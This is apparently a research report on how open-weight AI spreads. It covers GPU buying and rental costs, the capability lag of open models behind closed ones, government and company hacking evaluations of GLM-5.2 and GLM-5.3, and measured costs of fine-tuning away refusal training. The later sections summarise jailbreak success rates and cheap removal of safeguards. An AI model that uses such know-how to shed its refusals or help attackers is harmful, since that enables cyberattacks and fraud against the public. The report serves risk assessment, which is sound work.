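Most forecasts are for higher GPU prices, though several are only rumours. On 4 November, Leong (2026) predicted in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month* that Nvidia would raise list prices by up to $500, as AMD had already done. TechRadar's *Nvidia GPU price hike rumor suggests RTX 5070 Ti could end up* reported a rumour that the RTX 5080, a 16 GB card, could cost $3,000. Its lowest US price in October was $2,200. In TechRadar's *'GPU pricing to climb significantly' warns PC maker*, a PC manufacturer predicted that high prices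 could last for some time. Nvidia's next generation of gaming cards is rumoured to arrive in 2027, perhaps in the first half, but these cards would need scarce memory too, so they might not bring prices down.

Akash Network, a marketplace for rented processors, forecast in the autumn that newer hardware would cost 10% to 20% more to rent in 2027, although new data centres and ageing chips would put downward pressure on prices. The forecast started from a median H100 rent of $3.38 an hour in August. By November the same index had risen 16% to $3.92, so most of the forecast increase had happened before 2027 began. Forecasts of falling prices also call for caution, since anyone who projected the German price cuts of spring 2026 forward in May would have been badly wrong by August.

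### What renting costs

Someone who needs a powerful processor for an evening can rent one instead of buying it. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices from 75 providers. In November 2026, the median hourly price was $0.48 for an RTX 4090 and $0.72 for an RTX 5090. Data-centre processors cost more, at $1.94 for an A100, $3.92 for an H100 and $7.99 for the newer B200. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, the hospital's 1.3 GPU-hour fine-tuning run would cost about a dollar on a rented RTX 5090.

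Prices vary widely around these medians. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s in July for as little as $1.38 an hour on marketplaces and as much as $12.29 on the largest clouds. Google's list price for a server with eight H100s was $88.49 an hour, or about $11 per GPU. Fine-tuning a model the size of GLM-5.3 requires roughly one such server, and renting it for four hours would cost $354 at Google's price or $125 at Sarı's median.

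GPU rental marketplaces are cheap partly because they don't own some of the hardware they rent out. Anyone who owns an RTX 5090 can list it on Lium, which rents by the second with no minimum and showed prices of $0.50 to $0.85 an hour. Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPUs from $1.39/hr* lists the same card at $0.69 an hour in its "community" tier, half the price in the title. TechRadar's *You can now rent a $3000 Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU* reports that SaladCloud had more than 60,000 GPUs in late 2025, from both data centres and private owners, and rented out an RTX 5090 from $0.25 an hour.

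Rents for data-centre processors rose in 2026, though by much less than the retail price of graphics cards. A one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Rents for Sarı's group of mainstream processors, which includes the H100 and the RTX 4090, rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, while rents for processors from before 2020 fell 40%. Rents for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but much of that rise may come from more powerful chips joining the group, such as the RTX 5090, which did not exist in October 2024.

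The gap between rental and retail prices is clearest for the RTX 5090. Its retail price roughly quadrupled in the year to October 2026, but it still rents for less than a dollar an hour. The difference between SaladCloud's $0.25 and Lium's $0.50 is weak evidence that the lowest rents doubled across the market, because the offers come from different companies. One plausible reason for the gap is that many owners bought their cards at the old price, so whatever they earn above the cost of electricity is profit.

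Low rents may not last if retail prices stay where they are, because an owner could earn more by selling the card. Renting is also sometimes harder than posted prices suggest. SemiAnalysis found processors of every type sold out in early 2026. In Sarı's November data, only 35% of RTX 5090 listings and 30% of H100 listings were confirmed as available, though the stock status of some of the others was unknown. These figures are shares of listings, not of physical processors.

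### When buying is cheaper than renting

A buyer pays once and then only for electricity, so buying becomes cheaper after

break-even hours = purchase price ÷ (hourly rent − hourly electricity cost)

An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 10 cents an hour, so each hour of use saves the owner 62 cents compared with renting. The table applies the formula to four cases. The last case uses a price of $25,000 to $35,000 for a single H100, from Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026).

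| Purchase | Price | Rented alternative, per hour | Break-even | At four hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 at launch price | $1,999 | $0.72 | 3,200 hours | 2.2 years |
| RTX 5090 in October 2026 | $9,400 | $0.72 | 15,100 hours | 10 years |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | $6,995 | $3.92 (one H100) | 1,800 hours | 1.2 years |
| Eight H100s, without the server | $200,000–280,000 | $31.36 | 6,600–9,200 hours | 4.5–6.3 years |

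At the October price, the card would have to run day and night for 21 months to pay for itself. Few people use a home computer that much, and many would replace the card before then.

The comparison makes the DGX Spark look like a better purchase than it is, because an H100 reads its memory about 12 times as fast and can write roughly 12 times as much text in an hour. A DGX Spark would have to run for about 22,000 hours, or two and a half years without a break, to write as much as $6,995 of H100 time produces. The H100 has this advantage only if the user can keep it busy. A person who asks a question every few minutes gets little benefit from the extra speed and also pays for the idle time.

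Resale can greatly change what a card ends up costing. Someone who bought an RTX 5090 for $2,250 in September 2025 could probably have used it for a year and then sold it for twice as much. A buyer at $9,400 could instead lose thousands of dollars on resale if the shortage ends.

Privacy may matter more than the break-even point to a hospital or a dissident, and also to someone who wants to hide a crime.

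### Who already owns capable hardware

Every month, Valve surveys the computers of people who use Steam, its PC game store. In July 2026, 25.9% of them had 16 GB of graphics memory and 5.43% had 24 GB, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey*. TechRadar reported that 36% had 16 GB or more and 47% had 8 GB or less. An 8 GB card can run small models, and a 24 GB card can train an adapter for a model with 33 billion parameters.

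Far fewer people own the top card, the RTX 5090. It made up 0.41% of the survey, according to The FPS Review's *Trends from the April 2026 Steam Hardware Survey*. That share would be 410,000 cards per 100 million computers.

The memory figures may be unreliable. HotHardware suspects that 16 GB leads only because of a quirk in how Steam counts, since the most common single card is still the RTX 3060, which has 12 GB. In April, the RTX 5080 and RTX 5070 Ti, both 16 GB cards, together had only a 3% share. The share of computers with 16 GB was just 6.8% in August 2025, and it seems unlikely to have nearly quadrupled in a year of rising prices. Valve admitted in February 2026 that the survey had misreported the memory of some cards (NewMaxx, 2026, *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings*), so some of the increase may come from a change in counting.

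In the July survey, the share of computers with 64 GB of graphics memory rose by half a percentage point, according to Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs*. No consumer graphics card has that much, so the survey probably counts memory that some computers share between the main processor and the graphics unit. Such a machine may well be able to run a large model, but more slowly than a graphics card with 64 GB of its own memory would.

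The survey also omits computers without Steam, such as most office workstations and university machines, and the DGX Sparks that people bought specifically for AI. It can therefore be used to estimate roughly how many gamers could run a model at home, but it is a poor measure of how much capable hardware exists. Even if the true share of 24 GB cards were half the reported share, there would be millions of them.

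Newcomers can buy used cards from this stock. Nvidia no longer makes the RTX 40 series, and the remaining cards are often second-hand or come from cryptocurrency mining, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026*. They have also become expensive, because buyers who can't afford a new card will pay more for an old one. Used sales don't increase the number of cards, but they can move a card from a gamer who hardly uses its memory to someone who wants it for AI.

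### What higher prices do to access

For someone who already owns an RTX 5090, the cost of running a model (*r* in the formula for the cost of misuse) is still about 10 cents an hour in electricity, despite the shortage and higher card prices. For a renter, it is about 72 cents an hour. Only someone who buys a new machine has to spend thousands of dollars, and there are cheaper options than the RTX 5090. A Strix Halo desktop holds larger models for little more than a third of the price, but it generates text more slowly.

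So the shortage mainly leads new users to buy a slower machine, run a smaller model, or rent. Renting could make misuse slightly easier to trace, since rental companies keep customer records. This advantage is smaller on rental marketplaces, where the computer may belong to a private individual in a distant country and a job may last only minutes.

High prices are also unlikely to shut out the most dangerous buyers. A criminal group that expects to earn $100,000 from fraud can treat a $9,400 card as a business expense, but a student can't, nor can a small clinic that wants to keep patient records on its own premises. Renting won't help the clinic if it isn't allowed to send the records elsewhere, or an activist without a bank card.

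The number of capable machines also kept growing despite the shortage. Manufacturers still shipped new cards in 2026, and most old ones kept working. In July, when prices were already climbing, the share of Steam users with 24 GB of graphics memory rose by another quarter of a percentage point.

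## How capable the models that fit on consumer hardware are

The best models that fit on a single consumer graphics card are probably about as capable as the leading closed models of a year earlier. Most estimates put the largest open-weight models, which need a server, only three to eight months behind. Both figures are capability lags, the time between a capability first appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in an open model of the given size. News about open models catching up is usually about the large ones, which few people can run at home.

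### How researchers measure the lag

Most researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high on a test and counting the time since its release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag this way, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

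A lag of this kind looks backward. It shows when closed models were as good as today's open ones, and open models may need more or less time than that to match today's closed leaders. It also starts from a model's public release, although developers have their models earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

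Because models improve in jumps, a small difference in score can change the estimated lag between open and closed models by months. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on it in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. So K2.6 came out more than eight months after GPT-5, which it narrowly beat, and five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which it did not match. Epoch's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, wide enough to include the score of GPT-5.5, a leading closed model released three days later.

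### The best open-weight models of any size

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed state-of-the-art closed models on Epoch AI's index by four months on average, or 8 points. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points, but given the margins of error, the difference is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks each model can complete. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's overview *Open-weight models* lists about seven months for a test with photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

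There is no clear trend over time either. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in summer 2026. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, reported that the gap on one Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since summer 2024, and that a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this result because the average gap over 18 of the company's tests had stayed just under five months. On that date, Raschka's calculation, which used a related index, still gave a lag of three months.

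Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are. Anyone can download the questions, so a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident. In mid-2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores.

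Government testing of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 provides some evidence for this pattern. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, downloaded the weights and ran them at 8-bit precision on its own cloud servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, and was roughly level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

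| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
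| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. The test being private can't fully explain the gap, because the gap on ExploitBench, which is public, is also large. A test's difficulty also affects the gap it shows. Nearly every leading model now gets almost full marks in school mathematics, so a test of it can hardly show a gap. CAISI also tends to estimate longer lags than Epoch does. In May, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

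### Hacking ability

AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind closed models on hacking tasks. It had estimated a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

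AISI regards the network attack as the weaker evidence, because it has few tests of this kind and a stall may reflect poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The simulated network also had no active defenders. A full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Claude model.

CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on hacking. More recent results suggest a somewhat longer lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that lag for GLM-5.3 in October, using Epoch's hacking index. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the newest closed models. In April, two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, made some of the largest advances that AISI had seen, and AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make similar advances.

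CAISI also tested how readily GLM-5.2 helps with harmful requests while its safeguards are still in place. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a published jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI treats these results as a minimum because it tested only misuse through prompts.

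### Models that fit on one graphics card

None of the models discussed so far fits on a home graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models an RTX 5090 could run matched the leading closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch compared the models on two sets of exam questions (GPQA Diamond and the broader MMLU-Pro), Artificial Analysis' overall index, and LMArena, a rating based on which of two answers people prefer.

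Epoch's data include Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 31 billion parameters. It scored close to OpenAI's o1, which had come out almost eight months earlier, but well below GPT-5, which came out the following week.

| Measure | Qwen3 30B-A3B (July 2025) | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 71% | 75% | 85% |
| MMLU-Pro | 81% | 84% | 87% |
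| Artificial Analysis index | 53 | 52 | 69 |
| LMArena rating | 1,382 | 1,398 | 1,461 |

Epoch added that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer. If the lag measured on private tests were longer by as much as it is for large open models, it would be closer to one or two years.

Epoch's overview lists no later study of single-card models, but its index can be used for a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch lists as a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 in February 2026. At 4 bits, a model of that size takes about 20 GB, so it fits on the card. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 147.1 in April, which would make the lag 10 or 11 months. This is only one model, the margin of error on its score runs from 141 to 151, and the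 hosted version may differ from the one people can download. Still, the result falls within Epoch's original range.

### Why smaller models keep improving

One reason is that developers train small models on far more text than they used to. Epoch's overview reports that training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models use about 20 times as much data per parameter as researchers in 2022 considered optimal for a fixed training budget. The developer pays for the extra training once, and every user gets a model that needs less memory.

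Developers have also improved post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned from its main body of text practises tasks and learns how to respond. This can make a model more capable without adding parameters. Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains to more post-training on the base model it had used for GLM-5.2.

Distillation transfers ability from a strong model to a weaker one. A developer has the strong model answer a large number of questions, then trains the weaker model on the answers. DeepSeek did this with R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and several small Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the results:

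| Model | Parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter version kept about nine-tenths of R1's scores with a twentieth of the parameters, but the smallest version lost more than half of each score. Small models have particular trouble recalling facts, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* expresses doubt that a distilled model a hundred times smaller could keep the same broad range of abilities. Qwen 3.6, a dense model with 27 billion parameters, has the same limitation. According to Osman, it beats a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from a few months earlier. The article accompanying the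 talk limits this claim to some coding tests and notes that the larger model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

More efficient designs also help: mixture-of-experts models run faster, and compressed caches leave more memory for longer tasks.

Copying helps explain why open models stay close behind closed ones even when their developers spend far less. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. Open models took about 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of reliable agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era,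 but there have been only three eras, and the result depends on which models and tests they chose. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work.

Distillation from closed models probably speeds up this copying. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that distillation could make up for a several-fold shortage of computing power, though probably not a tenfold one. Distillation would help less if the leading companies kept their strongest models to themselves.

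### Why efficiency also helps the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that more efficient AI brings a given ability within reach of more people but doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the largest developers. Suppose a new method halves the computation needed to train a model to a certain level. More organisations can then afford that level, which the paper calls the access effect. A company with a thousand times their budget can also use the method to train a better model than any before, which the paper calls the performance effect. Because that company can still spend far more, it will tend to reach new capabilities first, and others will reach them later.

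The argument concerns training, but much of it applies to running models at home, because many of the techniques that improve a 30-billion-parameter model also improve a trillion-parameter one. Closed models have kept improving. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on Epoch's index in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, that rise would have taken about 13 months. Distillation is a partial exception to the argument, since it helps followers much more than leaders.

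For misuse, a model's absolute ability often matters more than how far it trails the best model. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent email can still write one after a better model appears. The performance effect may give defenders stronger tools, but people who have the older model keep its abilities.

### Whether dearer hardware slows the spread

The hardware cost of running a model with a given ability depends on the price of memory and on how much memory the model needs. Between September 2025 and October 2026, the price of an RTX 5090 rose about 4.2-fold in the United States. The memory needed for a given ability would have had to halve roughly every six months to offset that increase.

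It may have fallen faster. A study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which Osman cites for a "densing law", found that the number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every 3.5 months. At that rate, the requirement would have fallen 13-fold over the same period, and the cost of a given ability on an RTX 5090 would have dropped by about two-thirds despite the price rise. But the study evaluated 51 models before post-training, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and short programs, so long tasks may not follow the same pattern.

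Comparing two actual models gives a less clear answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b takes up 65 GB and scored 140.8 on Epoch's index in August 2025. Six months later, Qwen 3.5 Flash, which takes up about 20 GB, scored higher.

| Hardware | 65 GB at the earlier price | 20 GB in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (earlier price from September 2025) | about $4,600 | about $5,900 |
| DGX Spark (earlier price from its launch) | about $2,000 | about $1,100 |

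On the RTX 5090, the price rise more than cancelled the saving, while on the DGX Spark the cost almost halved. The comparison probably understates the saving, because it leaves out any small models released between February and October. A newcomer still has to pay for a whole machine, though, not just for 20 GB of a graphics card.

Higher hardware prices therefore seem to have slowed the spread of fast single-card systems to new buyers, but probably not the spread of local AI as a whole. People who already own a card can run better models at no extra cost. Osman gives the example of the RTX 3090, a 24 GB card from 2020 that once ran Llama 2 and now runs 27-billion-parameter models that can work as coding agents.

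Osman forecasts that one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and calls this conservative. The densing law gives a similar date. GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion parameters, roughly 21 times as many as the 35 billion or so that fit comfortably on the card. Halving the parameter count the necessary 4.4 times would take a little over 15 months from June 2026, until autumn 2027. Epoch's single-card lag implies an earlier date. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so a lag of 6 to 12 months would put equivalent single-card models between June and December 2026. If the lag in practical use is closer to two years, late 2027 is about right.

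Osman, who founded a company that helps customers run AI on their own machines, made an earlier forecast in December 2025 that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on one 96 GB workstation card. He says this came true by March, but that is hard to confirm. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, while Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January that is far larger than such a card can hold, scored only 148.2.

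All these projections assume that developers will keep publishing strong small models. Alibaba made both of the Qwen models compared with closed ones here, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes the company as leaning towards closed releases. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, progress on home machines would depend more on the remaining developers.

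## How quickly and cheaply safety training is removed

Refusal training is the one safeguard that stays with a model after someone downloads it, and researchers have repeatedly removed it at little cost. Published computing costs range from under 20 cents for a closed OpenAI model in 2023 to $4,400 for the far larger GLM-5.3 in 2026. None of this work required owning a powerful computer. Teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks can be much harder than removing its refusals.

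### Why refusal is easy to undo

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict trillions of tokens of general text. Refusal training comes later, uses far less data and leaves that knowledge in place.

The developer also has a harder job than the attacker, because it has to teach the model to make distinctions, such as explaining to a student how ransomware works but refusing to write any for an extortionist. An attacker who doesn't care about such distinctions only has to make the model more willing to answer, and it already answers nearly all other requests. The hypothesis behind adapter training, that adapting a model requires only a simple change to its weights, may help explain why so little training is enough.

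OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b suggest how much knowledge refusals can hide. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the model a biology test that requires long written answers. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it outscored human experts. The researchers attribute the gains in their biology tests partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to it getting better at biology, but it could hardly have improved so much if it had known little to begin with.

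### Measured costs since 2023

In one of the best-known early results, from 2023, fine-tuning OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents in fees, made it answer most harmful prompts. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, summarises the research. The fine-tuning ran on OpenAI's own service, so OpenAI could respond by checking customers' examples more strictly. Meta could not do this for Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model whose safety training was also undone by ten examples.

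The cost of removing safety training from open-weight models soon fell. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports doing so for less than $200 on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. By the following summer, the process took one minute on a single GPU for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 30 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter version (Volkov, *Badllama 3*, 2024).

The table compares these results with two later ones, for gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.3. The dollar figures for Llama 3 use the median H100 rental price from November 2026. A dash marks a missing figure.

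| Year | Model | GPU-hours | Computing cost | Refusals before | Refusals after | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | – | under $0.20 | Most harmful prompts | A minority | – |
| 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 13 billion | – | under $200 | Most | Largely gone | Little |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.02 | about $0.07 | Most | Largely gone | Little |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.5 | about $2 | Most | Largely gone | Little |
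| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, 117 billion | – | – | Most | Near 0% | None on science questions |
| 2026 | GLM-5.3, 753 billion | 2,200 | $4,400 | Over 90% | 2–12% | None on science questions |
| 2026 | GLM-5.3, estimate for a practised team | 600 | $1,200 | – | – | – |

The refusal rates are only roughly comparable, since each team used its own set of harmful prompts. A model that rarely refuses may still give poor answers. The tests for lost ability mostly use short exam questions, which might miss damage that shows up only in long tasks.

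Removing the safety training from GLM-5.3 took 4,400 times as many GPU-hours as removing it from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the difference in size can't explain that. GLM-5.3 has about 11 times as many parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for each token, so by the usual formula it needs less computation per training token than Llama 3, which uses all 70 billion. The GLM-5.3 figure probably includes experiments that a more experienced team would skip, which would explain why the estimate for such a team is much lower. Even that estimate is 1,200 times the Llama 3 figure, and it is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from stricter testing, less efficient use of many processors, or safety training that has become harder to undo.

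### What GLM-5.3 can do

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published its weights two weeks later. The model drew attention because it can write exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to do something its owner never permitted. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, compared it with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview that spring as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. It gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

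Several other organisations also tested GLM-5.3. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and the security company Irregular published one in late October, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The Anthropic and CAISI scores below are those Vonk reports.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
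| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2: 0% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym, best of three attempts, with partial credit | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |
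| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | Best result so far for an openly available model |

Anthropic's and CAISI's results both suggest that GLM-5.3 had roughly reached the level of the leading models that spring, although Anthropic's make it look almost level with the best and CAISI's make it look far behind. CAISI put it about four months behind the best US models on a combined measure, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3 came out.

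The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests are small enough to be chance. Four successes in 100 tasks, up from zero for GLM-5.2, are also weak evidence for Anthropic's view that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. A separate test makes a large improvement more credible. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) on the news site 日本時事新聞.

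One of Anthropic's own researchers also had GLM-5.3 work on a local copy of a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known flaw in Chrome into a working series of exploits. That took 20 minutes of a person's time and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A security specialist directed each session, so the results don't show what a beginner could achieve.

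### What it took to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards

GLM-5.3 refuses when someone openly asks it to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues tried several simple ways around this in simulated tests. Their success rates ranged from 64%, for a method that didn't change the weights, to 100%, for the model with altered weights.

According to Vonk, Anthropic's alteration took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400. The model's refusal rate for clearly harmful requests fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, and its score on science questions did not drop. Anthropic estimated that a team with previous experience would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or about $1,200. With 24 GPUs, 2,200 GPU-hours takes about four days and 600 takes about one. Other people had already put altered versions online within days of the model's release.

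Both dollar figures assume a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. At the median H100 rent in November 2026, the same work would cost about $8,600 or $2,350. Even the higher figure is less than the lowest US price of a single RTX 5090 in October.

None of Anthropic's methods worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Two of the three methods require a kind of access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers, which makes the comparison a little unequal. But an attacker would face the same restriction, so the comparison still fairly measures how much protection each company's model has in practice.

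Z.ai disputes that it neglected safety. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company said it had protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. It said it had designed these protections to allow legitimate work such as fixing bugs and authorised security testing. Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks to finish its safety evaluation. Vonk notes that Anthropic's report does not mention this delay. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Both accounts can be accurate, because the refusal training is the only one of these protections that comes with the downloaded weights, and Anthropic removed it.

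Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, as Vonk points out, because GLM-5.3 competes with its closed models at a low price. Its report ends by calling for government testing of whatever Z.ai releases next. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) places the report in a wider dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Z.ai also has an interest, and advertises the model's defensive uses. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

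Two government bodies and Irregular, as well as Anthropic, found GLM-5.3 unusually good at hacking for an open model, but the figures for the cost of removing its safety training come from Anthropic alone. Anthropic's figure is far higher than the earlier ones for smaller models, whereas a company that wanted to make open weights look dangerous would have reason to publish a low one. Altered copies also appeared quickly, which suggests that people with much less money than Anthropic could do the work.

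### Removing refusals and adding abilities

Removing refusals gives a user access to what the model can already do. Adding capabilities requires further training. The best evidence on how far such training can go is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, in which Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking before its release in August 2025.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps $1 million to $10 million. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do extensive further training on a finished one. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective in-house methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it on biology problems with access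 to the web, and on hacking puzzles. They kept the altered weights private.

The first step reduced refusals to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. The second step achieved less. On four internal biology tests, the altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though some of the training targeted this weakness. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web access.

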